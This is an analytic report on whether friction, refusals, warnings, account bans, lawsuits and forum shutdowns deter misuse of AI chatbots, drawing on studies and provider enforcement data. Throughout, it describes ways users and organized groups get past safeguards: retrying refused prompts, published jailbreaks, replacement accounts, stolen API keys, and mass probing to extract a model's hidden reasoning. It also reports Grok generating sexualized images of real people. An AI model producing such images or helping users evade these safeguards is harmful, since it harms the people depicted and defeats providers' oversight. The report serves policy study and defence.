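Averaged across the table, the direct request reduced AI use by about 6 percentage points and each obstacle by 7 or 8. The hint had no reliable effect. The request and the obstacles seemed to work independently, so combining them reduced AI use more than either did alone. But each group had only about 80 people, too few to tell whether obstacles work better than requests.

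The estimates come from software that Veselovsky and colleagues trained to recognize AI-written summaries. In an earlier sample of 168 workers, it classified 55 percent of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text, and 9 percent when the worker hadn't. The software makes mistakes, but it doesn't rely on workers to report their AI use honestly.

Among workers who faced no obstacle, 15.8 percent of those with no instruction admitted using ChatGPT, compared with 3.0 percent of those who got the direct request. A researcher relying on a survey would have concluded that the request nearly eliminated AI use, but the software's estimate fell by less than 4 points. The request may mainly have made people less willing to admit using AI. Chance may also explain part of the drop in admissions, because the request didn't reduce them among workers who couldn't copy and paste. But workers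 clearly did hide their AI use, since only 11 of the 31 with the most obvious signs of it, such as an impossibly fast finish, admitted it.

The obstacles probably worked because crowd workers use AI to save time, and retyping a long abstract uses up much of the time saved. But chatbots can now read images, so showing the text as an image would hardly slow anyone down today. The workers also weren't angry, curious about a model's limits, or otherwise keen to defy the researchers, and they could easily write the summary themselves. The results therefore apply more to students and employees in a hurry than to jailbreakers. ICML's ban on AI for reviewers, who were also short of time, likewise reduced AI use without ending it.

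### Refusals as a kind of effort

A chatbot's refusal also adds effort. It blocks one request, but the user can usually type another within a minute. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, most people who had met a refusal had tried to get around at least one. This result may make refusals look less effective than they are, because it counts anyone who gave up after nine refusals but tried to get around a tenth.

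The effort needed to get past refusals grows with the refusal rate. Suppose each attempt takes a minute and the system refuses a fraction *r* of attempts. A user then needs 1/(1 − *r*) attempts on average, and his chance of succeeding within *n* attempts is 1 − *r*ⁿ. The refusal rates here are invented.

| Share of attempts refused | Average attempts needed | Chance of success within ten minutes |
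|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 89% |
| 90% | 10 | 65% |
| 98% | 50 | 18% |

If the refusal rate rises from 80 to 98 percent, a user needs 50 attempts on average, instead of 5, to get a request through. Someone who is only mildly interested will probably give up long before that. So a safeguard that a determined person can eventually defeat may still prevent most violations by everyone else.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is unrealistic. Users learn from their failures, and anyone who copies a published jailbreak skips most of the work until the provider blocks that jailbreak.

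The effect of added effort also depends on the user's alternatives. If he can get the same thing from another chatbot in two minutes, he has no reason to spend fifty on this one. The refusal then keeps him from breaking one company's usage policy but does little to protect anyone he intends to harm. If the alternative is much worse or harder to find, the same refusal could prevent the harm.

If a provider explains exactly why it refused a request, the novelist with the murder scene could make clear that the scene is fiction or cut a detail she doesn't need, but someone planning a real assault could work out what to conceal. A provider can reasonably be specific about rules on gore and vaguer about rules on weapons, because a mistake about weapons could do far more damage.

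### What happened when Grok made it easy

xAI's chatbot Grok shows what can happen when a company removes friction. Anyone wanting a sexual deepfake once had to find a tool, upload pictures of the victim, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe how Grok's integration into the social network X reduced these four steps to one. A user could reply to a woman's photo with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread.

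xAI introduced image editing in December 2025. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the campaign group estimated from a sample that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. Some 23,000 of them showed children. It's unlikely that so many people suddenly acquired new excuses that month. The feature made the images much easier to produce, although the public setting may have helped too. Users could see other people making such requests and getting what they asked for, which is good evidence for the excuse that everyone does it.

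After an outcry in January 2026, xAI said it had added safeguards against sexualized images of real people. In an independent study after the change, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, and analyzed 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An AI model picked out likely cases, and a researcher checked each one. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05 percent, a user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had complied. The share falls to 2.94 percent without the 57 conversations in which users said they were the person in the picture.

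The limits didn't stop the practice, which continued throughout the five weeks. It is much harder to tell whether they reduced it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted images, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations, so subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless. The 3 percent is also a share of only the conversations in which Grok produced a picture, so it would leave out refusals even if Grok had turned down nine sexual requests for every one it granted. If the limits had driven away many of the people who used Grok for images of any kind, the number of sexual images could have fallen sharply while the share stayed the same.

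IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform in June. Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence by then that the new limits were effective, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), though that doesn't show that they failed. xAI could show whether the limits worked by publishing how many requests for such material Grok received and refused each month, before and after the change.

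xAI also moved image generation behind a paid tier. Payment takes effort and makes a user easier to identify, so it could deter some people. But Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents which argued that xAI was making money from the feature without dealing with the danger.

The same study suggests which users a warning or short delay might deter. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people. Most appeared only once, but 170 repeat requesters were responsible for 56 percent of the cases, and the nine most active for 20 percent, or about 34 each. Since the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations, the true numbers per person must be higher. A warning or delay might put off someone who was joining in with a joke. It seems unlikely to deter someone who has already made dozens of these images, and a provider would need a stronger response for those nine accounts.

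### Four ways a warning might work

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI began using warnings against a much more serious violation, trying to find child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced measures that "interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help". ChatGPT now responds to these attempts by explaining the consequences, removing the conversation and pausing the person's access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Specialist support remains available during the pause. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

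A warning like this can work in at least four ways, and each should affect different people.

A warning can tell users about a rule they didn't know. Some may not realize that an AI-generated image can be illegal, or that asking for an illegal one breaks OpenAI's rules. If ignorance was the only problem, they should stop for good once warned. Warnings won't help much with a rule that everybody knows, as Vance and colleagues' experiment with employees suggested.

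A person alone with a chatbot may feel that nobody is watching, and an immediate warning also shows him that this is wrong. Police forces rely partly on the same effect when they buy search advertisements aimed at people looking for paid cyberattacks. But a user who stops only because one company noticed him may look for a service that won't. A vague sense that someone might be watching may not be enough to stop people. In the experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, workers who knew that researchers were tracking ChatGPT use on crowdwork sites were no less likely to use it. That information was about crowd workers in general, whereas OpenAI's warning is about what the user has just typed.

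Third, a warning removes the excuse of ignorance. Before seeing it, users can tell themselves they didn't know the rule, and for some that is true. Afterward they can't tell themselves that or say it in an appeal. This should prevent second violations more than first ones, since the first has usually happened by the time the warning appears. Users can still switch to another excuse, as the students Kim and colleagues interviewed readily did.

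Finally, a warning may work simply by interrupting people. Someone acting on impulse, as Jesse was when he sent out deepfakes of his former girlfriend, may feel differently after a 24-hour pause, even if he didn't read the warning. The pause would do little to stop a habit that returns every evening.

OpenAI's warning combines all four and adds an offer of help. The offer might reach people who already hate what they are doing, such as the man on Reddit who said he was addicted to making deepfakes of his friends.

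Combining legal information, the prospect of a police report and a day's pause makes practical sense, but if fewer people tried again after the warning, any of the three could be the cause. A provider could separate these effects by randomly giving some users the pause without the explanation, and others the same pause with a different explanation, then counting new attempts over the following months. Researchers can run trials of this kind. Newsroom America mentions that two of the academics who advised OpenAI, Caoilte Ó Ciardha and Joel Scanlan, had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. A trial on ChatGPT would miss people who moved to another tool, so a fall in repeat attempts would be an upper limit on how many had stopped.

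### Do people stop noticing?

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it and become less likely to obey it. Psychologists call this habituation. It has been a problem for computer security warnings for years, and chatbots could easily make it worse because a frequent user has dozens of conversations a week.

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested frequent warnings on 45 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude. Their browser extension used a second AI model to check each of the chatbot's replies and put a small colored label underneath. In the first week, the extension recorded problems without showing them. In the second week, participants could see the labels and click them for an explanation. Most warnings were about the chatbot's behavior, such as stating a doubtful fact too confidently, though a few categories covered attempts to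 get around safeguards or deceive people.

Forty-four of the 45 participants said the warnings had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behavior changed much less. Users questioned, checked or corrected the chatbot in their next message after 8.7 percent of flagged replies when the warning was hidden and 10.8 percent when it was visible. The difference wasn't statistically significant in a comparison of each person's two weeks. Participants also reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the second week, and some explained that they had come to treat the extension as a safety net.

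When the extension found nothing wrong, it displayed "No issues detected", and one participant said this "makes me trust the information more". Similarly, someone who wants to break a usage policy may assume that if a chatbot warns him about some requests, it has approved all the others.

The study can't show how quickly people stop noticing warnings, because participants saw them for only about a week and Elangovan and colleagues didn't measure whether attention declined. They also paid participants up to $40 extra for rating warnings, which gave them a reason to keep reading messages they might otherwise have ignored and made habituation harder to detect. The number of warnings still suggests how habituation could develop. The extension flagged 44 percent of replies in the second week. Each participant got about 24 warnings, counting repeated warnings about the same problem as one. Seven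 of the 45 participants thought there were too many, and five wanted more.

Participants also rated warnings about their own conduct poorly. They found 80 percent of warnings about relying on a chatbot for health or legal matters helpful, compared with one of the five rated warnings about getting around restrictions and one of the four about impersonation or fraud. Nine ratings are too few to prove anything by themselves, but it would be natural for people to resent being accused, even if they welcome advice that protects them.

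Such resentment could lead to reactance, where a user persists out of annoyance. Veselovsky and colleagues found no sign of this, since directly asking workers not to use AI reduced their use of it. But those workers had agreed to do the task and were being paid by the people making the request. A subscriber who sees the chatbot as something he bought may react more like the Reddit users who found the researchers' chatbot condescending.

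Warnings will probably keep people's attention longer if they are rare, specific and followed by a consequence. Users would soon stop noticing a reminder of the usage policy above every conversation. OpenAI's 24-hour pause is harder to overlook, because the user can't dismiss it and carry on.

### What it costs everyone else

Any warning that appears automatically will sometimes appear to the wrong person. When the violation is rare, even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the time. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is a real attempt to get child abuse material. A filter catches 95 percent of these attempts, and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of all other conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag

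100 × 0.95 = 95 real attempts, and

999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 innocent conversations.

About 91 percent of the warnings would go to people who had done nothing wrong. If the provider reduced the false alarm rate to 1 in 100,000, only about 10 warnings would be mistaken, and 90 percent of the people warned would be real violators. These numbers are invented, but they show that the false alarm rate can matter more than the share of violations a filter catches.

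Providers can reduce false flags. OpenAI estimated that its new tool for detecting abuse images would flag 48 percent fewer images than its old one while finding about the same number of abusive ones, Newsroom America reports. If 30 of every 100 images flagged by the old tool were abusive, the new tool would flag 52 images and still find about 30 abusive ones. At fal, one of the companies that tried the new tool, human reviewers confirmed 72 percent of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. That is a good result for a difficult task, but a company that closed accounts based on the flag alone would still make many serious mistakes. Testing a model's safeguards is also unusually hard in this area because, as OpenAI has pointed out, the law forbids testers from using real or simulated abuse material.

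People working against abuse may be among those most at risk of a mistaken warning. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a programmer said their account had been suspended although they used ChatGPT only for coding. They suspected that a Discord moderation bot they had built caused the suspension, because its instructions listed the kinds of material it should delete. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify this story, and a guilty person might tell a similar one. But a filter that looks for certain words could plausibly flag an instruction to remove such material as a request for it.

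Friction does less harm to each person but affects many more people. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers directly not to use AI, even the summaries that the software classified as human-written contained fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. The request may have made people write worse summaries. Or the workers' own writing may not have changed, and more AI-written summaries may have slipped past the software and raised the average when there was no request. Showing the abstract as an image makes it harder for blind workers to read, because screen readers can't easily read text in a picture, and the experiment didn't measure this effect. Disabling copying and pasting also took away one of the researchers' best clues to who was using AI.

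These drawbacks are easier to justify when the harm from misuse is serious and the penalty for a first flag is mild. A mistaken 24-hour pause costs someone a day, but a mistaken account closure may cost them years of work and a tool they need for their job. OpenAI lets users appeal warnings as well as suspensions and closures, which is useful because an uncorrected warning could count against someone later.

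A first warning also can't work unless the user receives it. The programmer's suspension notice referred to an earlier warning, but they searched their inbox and couldn't find one. If it never arrived, it could not have informed them, deterred them or given them a chance to fix the bot, and its only effect was to make the suspension look deserved.

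## Do account bans and lawsuits deter misuse of AI?

If a user ignores a warning, the provider can close the account, and in rare cases it may report the user to the police or sue. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That number is of little use in judging whether bans discourage people from misusing AI, and some of the most determined violators returned within days.

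### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI mainly uses software to look for violations. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), its tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Because software can miss what a user intended, trained staff then examine flagged activity in context, including the rest of the conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, ask for a closer review or decide that the user broke the policy.

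OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists penalties that include warnings, account limits and termination. The choice depends partly on how serious the violation was and whether the user had broken the rules before. OpenAI says on its help pages that users who don't correct their behavior after a warning may lose their accounts. For the worst offenses, the company aims to revoke access immediately, without a warning. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

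Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how a team at the company investigates serious misuse. The team combines the company's own detection tools with tips from partners and public information, tries to identify who is responsible, and bans the accounts involved. Users of both companies can appeal.

OpenAI also notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. It made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, so it isn't clear whether this number is high.

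### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic has published the number of accounts it banned in four half-year periods, in reports from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last column of the table shows reversals divided by appeals. These figures are approximate because Anthropic rounds its numbers and may have decided some appeals after the period in which users filed them.

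| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Perhaps misuse increased, Anthropic got better at finding it, or Claude had more users. Bans can rise even when deterrence is working. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a chatbot and the provider catches and bans 10 percent of them, or 100 people. It then raises its detection rate to 30 percent, which scares half of the 1,000 into stopping. The provider now bans 150 of the remaining 500, so bans have risen by 50 percent even though half as many people are misusing the chatbot.

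Anthropic may also have changed which bans it counts. Its two 2025 reports mention only bans for breaking the usage policy, while its two 2026 reports also mention bans for breaking the terms of service or regional restrictions. If the earlier totals left those out, they aren't comparable with the later ones.

Ban totals also count accounts rather than people. In its September 2026 report on serious misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI developer Moonshot of reaching Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Banning them all would add 5,380 to the total, even though they were linked to one company. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only cases with enough detail to study, so the figure doesn't show how many of the millions of bans were for hacking.

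Anthropic's ban totals leave out everyone it didn't catch. They also count someone who opens and loses five accounts as five bans, which makes returning users look like successes. The share of banned people who come back within six months would be more useful, though a provider could count only the ones it recognized.

OpenAI's figures are even less useful because its *Trust & transparency* page doesn't give a total for banned accounts. According to the page, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, compared with Anthropic's 15,079. But these figures don't count bans, and the difference partly depends on how many users each company has and what its products can do.

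OpenAI also has to publish data on its enforcement in the European Union. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company classifies warnings as suspensions and counts each action separately when it takes several against one piece of content. The suspension total would therefore overstate how many people lost access.

### Deterring others and disabling the offender

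A ban can reduce misuse in two ways. It can take away the offender's tool, which criminologists call incapacitation. This works even on people who aren't afraid of punishment, but only until they get another account or find another chatbot. A ban can also deter the offender or others who might do the same, but they have to know about the ban and care about losing access.

Chatbot bans are poorly suited to deterring other users because they are private, whereas a social network user's followers may notice a suspension. A user who reads that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts still doesn't know what the account holders did or whether he is doing it too.

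*Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Twitter users who had used hateful language and followed an account that was later suspended. The experiment included about 4,300 users, according to CSMaP (2021), a social media research center at New York University. The researchers divided them into seven groups and sent no message to one. Users in the other six groups each got a tweet telling them about the suspension, which the sender suspected was for hateful language, and warning that they could be suspended too. Some versions mentioned only a temporary suspension, while others mentioned losing posts, friends and followers.

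When researchers warned Twitter users that they could be suspended, the users posted less hateful language, at least in the short term. The researchers had no power to suspend anyone, so the real risk hadn't changed, and people must have been reacting to being reminded of it. If so, the effect could fade, as the effect of a publicized crackdown on drunk driving can. Warnings may also deter chatbot users less, because they usually have no audience to lose, while people on Twitter may have spent years gaining followers.

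The risk of a ban on Twitter seems to have been low. *Like Sheep Among Wolves* (2018), an earlier study of hateful users, found that Twitter banned 55 of them, or about 9 percent, within three months, compared with 0.33 percent of all 100,000 users in the study. If the 9 percent risk stayed constant, a hateful user's chance of a ban within a year would be 1 − 0.91⁴, or about 31 percent, roughly the level at which Tyler's review suggests that people start to respond. But a user can post hundreds of hateful tweets in a year, so the risk from any one of them was tiny, and that may be the risk he has in mind when he is about to post.

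Platforms can also remove a post without penalizing the account. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) concluded from a study of Facebook that automated moderation makes people more likely to follow a community's rules. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a refusal, but chatbot users have no community watching them, so the result may not apply.

### Coming back after a ban

On February 10, 2026, an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (CP24, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the attacker had also used a second account. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return missed this account, and the company found it only after her name became public.

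O'Leary didn't say when the attacker opened the second account or what she used it for. The ban failed to keep her off ChatGPT, but without those details it's unclear whether a more effective ban would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI's other decision in June, not to tell the police, may have mattered more. The company made it because its reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning. It has since made its criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today. Losing a chatbot account is a trivial penalty for someone who is considering murder. A ban can also make that person harder to watch, because the company no longer sees what they type unless it recognizes their new account.

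Organized groups return even more easily. Anthropic's September report describes a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. One project involved making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform using new subscriptions under new identities. Some of the activity also moved elsewhere, because the platform sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse.

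Anthropic also accused people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of using Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, they quickly switched to a second pool.

Bans are a minor expense for an operation this large. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. If a replacement account cost $10 and lasted a week before Anthropic banned it (both figures are hypothetical), replacing accounts would add less than a fifth of a cent to the cost of each request. Anthropic would have to find new accounts within minutes, or make them much more expensive to open, for bans alone to make the campaign unprofitable.

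Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them so it can act against them all together. It has also had some success with stronger safeguards. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model but eventually gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they judged to be less well protected. Much of the safeguards' benefit therefore went to Anthropic rather than to the people those skills might be used against.

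Bans can also punish the wrong person when criminals use stolen access. One politically motivated hacker attacked European parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. The activity appears in the provider's records to come from the customer. Disabling a stolen key is still necessary, but it penalizes the victim and does little to stop a thief who has more keys.

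Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel, and it acknowledged that they aren't typical misuse. They show that determined groups can return, but they don't measure how often banned users do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly reported the return of a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. A student or bored teenager who loses an account may behave differently, and no public figures show whether such users more often give up or sign up again with another email address.

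### Identity checks

Bans would be harder to evade if they applied to a person rather than an email address. When Anthropic detects signs of reselling or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to prove their identity, and it bans the accounts of those who don't. OpenAI also deactivates accounts whose owners fail to complete a required check. In early November 2026, it began limiting how many paid accounts can share one device or payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心.

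These measures make a banned account harder to replace. They should affect ordinary users, who have one identity and perhaps two payment cards, more than they affect criminals. Anthropic's report describes a group that had passed identity verification for accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces and was storing the accounts for later use.

Identity checks also burden honest users. Some have no suitable document, and others share a computer with their family. Many people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts or their marriages, and may not want the company to have a copy of their passport as well. Checking only suspicious accounts, as Anthropic does, spares most people this intrusion, but someone banned for harassment could then return without a check if their new account looks normal.

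An identity check at one company has no effect at another. Anthropic shares some findings about serious misuse with other AI companies, which could help against organized groups. A shared blacklist of ordinary users would keep people out much more effectively, but a single mistake could block someone from every major chatbot.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Microsoft has gone further than bans in at least one case. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court, alleging that they had broken American law and Microsoft's acceptable use rules. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, who built tools for abusing AI services; providers, who adapted the tools and supplied them to users, often at several prices; and users, who made images with them.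 The group had broken into customers' Azure OpenAI accounts, and the images included sexual pictures of celebrities made without their consent, according to The Record.

Microsoft learned more about the operation through the lawsuit's first filing. According to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025), it amended the complaint in February 2025 to name four developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names.

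SC Media UK's *Microsoft Cracks Down on Global GenAI Cybercrime Network* relays Microsoft's account that its legal complaint caused a stir among the group's members. This is evidence that the complaint got their attention, which most bans don't do, but not that anyone made fewer images. The account also comes from the company that brought the case.

Suing suppliers makes more sense than the record industry's approach of suing individual users, because stopping one supplier could prevent far more misuse than stopping one customer. Being publicly named is also a heavier penalty than losing an account, particularly for someone who has worked under an alias. A developer in Iran may have little to fear from a court in Virginia, but one in Britain could lose his job or struggle to find another.

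The lawsuit doesn't seem to have deterred every seller. Kriminal, the chatbot that resold jailbroken access to Grok, was being advertised openly about 18 months after Microsoft named the developers. There might have been more such services without the lawsuit, but we can't tell from a single case. Storm-2139's customers also had some reason to feel safe, because the four people Microsoft named had all developed tools.

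### When the provider gets it wrong

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 25 times as many as in the previous six months. The true number of mistaken bans could be higher, because some innocent people don't appeal and others may lose their appeals. It is almost certainly far below 1.2 million, which is about how many of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistaken if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. Innocent people are more likely to appeal, and someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to.

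A wrongful ban can give a user an excuse to violate the policy later. Someone who paid for a subscription, followed the rules and lost his work anyway may feel entitled to open a second account under a false name. Friends who hear about the ban may also use it to excuse unrelated violations.

Banning users without notifying them makes this worse, as an apparent wave of bans at OpenAI in November 2026 shows. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described unverified reports from users, including some who paid $200 a month and some who said they had lost access to their saved chats. According to 机器之心, many of the closed accounts had been shared or used for reselling, but some people insisted that nobody else had used theirs. Many said they hadn't received an email about the closure.

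OpenAI had made no public statement when 机器之心 published its article, so people came up with their own explanations. Some were plausible, such as a crackdown on reselling before a new usage policy took effect on November 20. Others were more cynical, including the claim that OpenAI always closes accounts to free up computing power before it releases a new model. A user who believes this won't learn from a ban that he did anything wrong, and has no reason to change his behavior.

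The same article mentions a security researcher whom OpenAI had banned earlier for "Cyber Abuse" after he did some reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). OpenAI restored his account after 11 days, apologized, and told him it had never prohibited reverse engineering. The apology may have repaired some of the damage done by punishing him for something the rules didn't forbid.

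Appeals can add to the confusion. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted a reply that upheld the company's decision "to issue a warning", although the account had been closed. The reply added that OpenAI would consider no further appeals. The post gives only the user's side, and the user may have deserved the ban, but the reply didn't identify the rule they had broken.

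Fairer procedures of the kind Tyler describes might make banned users less likely to break the rules again, but nobody seems to have tested this with AI users. They would probably work best on people who broke a rule by mistake, or who made an excuse for breaking it but still accept the rule. They won't matter to a reseller who opens thousands of accounts.

### Why providers act fast and explain little

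Providers have good reason not to explain exactly how they detected a violation, because the user could then avoid making the same mistake next time. Detailed explanations would also help people who systematically test for ways around a model's safeguards. One AI developer described in Anthropic's September report sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would reveal the model's private reasoning. It then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

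AI companies also have reasons to ban accounts quickly. If Anthropic had let Alibaba's accounts keep running for 11 days while it considered an appeal, the campaign could have sent about 33 million more requests at its peak rate. Even a one-day delay could be too long when a user may be planning violence.

But neither argument justifies telling a user nothing. A company can tell a user which rule it thinks he broke without revealing how it caught him. If the notice reads "You resold access to your account," an innocent user learns what to dispute, while a guilty one learns nothing new. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users with details and reasons. Speed also matters mainly at the start, so a provider can suspend an account immediately and have a person review it within a day or two, before the ban becomes permanent. It could review long-time paying customers first, since they have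 the most to lose from a mistake and their accounts are less likely to be among 5,000 opened with disposable email addresses.

Platforms have the weakest case for secrecy when an independent reviewer asks for information. In the European Union, people can take disputes with social media platforms to bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe. RTÉ reported that the center received more than 500 disputes from Ireland between April 2025 and March 2026, and that most of the eligible ones were about suspended accounts. In the vast majority of those cases, the platforms were unable or unwilling to share the content behind the suspension, so the center often decided for the user by default.

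Those decisions don't show that the suspensions were wrong, because nobody had looked at the evidence. They don't satisfy users either. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) mentions weekly messages from people frustrated with the process. A platform that worries that disclosing its evidence would help people evade enforcement could show it to a reviewer in confidence. If it refuses, users can reasonably suspect that it has no good evidence.

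## What happens when a community or site is shut down?

Closing a forum or website affects everyone who uses it, while a ban removes only one account. Users lose the place where they learned methods, found an audience and heard each other's excuses. Some move elsewhere, which is the usual objection to closures, but the replacement has often been much smaller than the original, at least at first.

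### From r/deepfakes to MrDeepFakes

In February 2018, Reddit removed r/deepfakes, a forum mainly for putting celebrities' faces into pornography, about two months after it was created. The forum had more than 90,000 subscribers, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Twitter and Discord also banned deepfake communities. The website MrDeepFakes opened eight days after the Reddit ban.

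For a few years the new site was a poor replacement. One member wrote in August 2018 that the community had "lost a lot of its members" and might not survive another blow. From January 2020 to August 2021, the site's forum averaged about 725 posts a month, which Timmerman and colleagues calculated was 9.5 percent of the number in r/deepfakes' busiest month. This comparison probably exaggerates the decline, because r/deepfakes peaked when the technology was new and in the news. It also leaves out people who visited MrDeepFakes only to watch videos.

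By November 2023, MrDeepFakes had grown to about 43,000 videos with more than 1.5 billion views (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*). The Reddit ban would probably have seemed like a success in 2021, but it looked much less like one two years later. Still, interest in deepfakes was rising everywhere from 2021, and r/deepfakes might have grown even faster if Reddit had left it open.

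The ban also pushed some people who may only have wanted technical help toward pornography. Reddit had removed the pornography and the technical help together, and both reappeared on MrDeepFakes. Timmerman and colleagues found that 17 of 30 deepfake tutorials on YouTube linked to the pages of two popular programs, and those pages sent people to MrDeepFakes for advice. Someone who wanted to put their own face into a film scene could easily end up there.

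### Where deepfakes went after MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes closed on May 5, 2025, and its operators blamed a "critical service provider" for withdrawing its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request.

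In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined what happened next on 4chan and two other sites, which they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. Using a method called synthetic control, they compared each deepfake section with a mix of the same site's other pornographic sections, weighted to follow a similar path before the law and the closure. They treated any later gap between the deepfake section and this mix as the effect of the two events.

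| Section | Extra posts per week | Extra newly active contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86 percent were requests to make a sexual deepfake. Two other sections of Website B, for fakes and celebrities, showed no reliable change.

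These results are good evidence that the law and the closure together didn't reduce sexual deepfakes on the three sites in the following five months. They are weaker evidence that the closure caused the increases, because Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro didn't track individual users and the rise on Website A began in March, before either event. Their comparison sections were also mostly for ordinary pornography, so if AI image tools became better or more popular that spring, the deepfake sections would have grown faster anyway.

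The size of the increase also suggests that it didn't come only from former MrDeepFakes users. Up to November 2023, people had uploaded an average of about 140 videos a week to MrDeepFakes. Website A alone gained five times as many posts. Posts can contain pictures, which are easier to make than videos, and MrDeepFakes had been growing, but its users would still have had to post much more often to account for the increase.

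Any users who did move may have chosen different victims. MrDeepFakes claimed to accept only deepfakes of celebrities, though Han and colleagues found that it didn't enforce this rule well. On 4chan, people often described the victims as their girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. As far as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could tell, Website A ignores requests to remove images.

### The ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak

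Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025, when it had more than 229,000 members, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb. Reddit said only that the community had broken Rule 8, which usually covers interfering with normal use of the site. One person complained about the lack of warning. Some speculated that the prompts might have interfered with Reddit's deals to share data with AI companies. People who don't know what they did wrong can easily decide that the company is only protecting its revenue, as with OpenAI's unexplained account closures.

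PiunikaWeb also reported that former members were filling Discord servers but gave no figures, and nobody seems to have measured how many moved. Discord was already a major source of jailbreaks, so some former members may have belonged to groups there before the ban.

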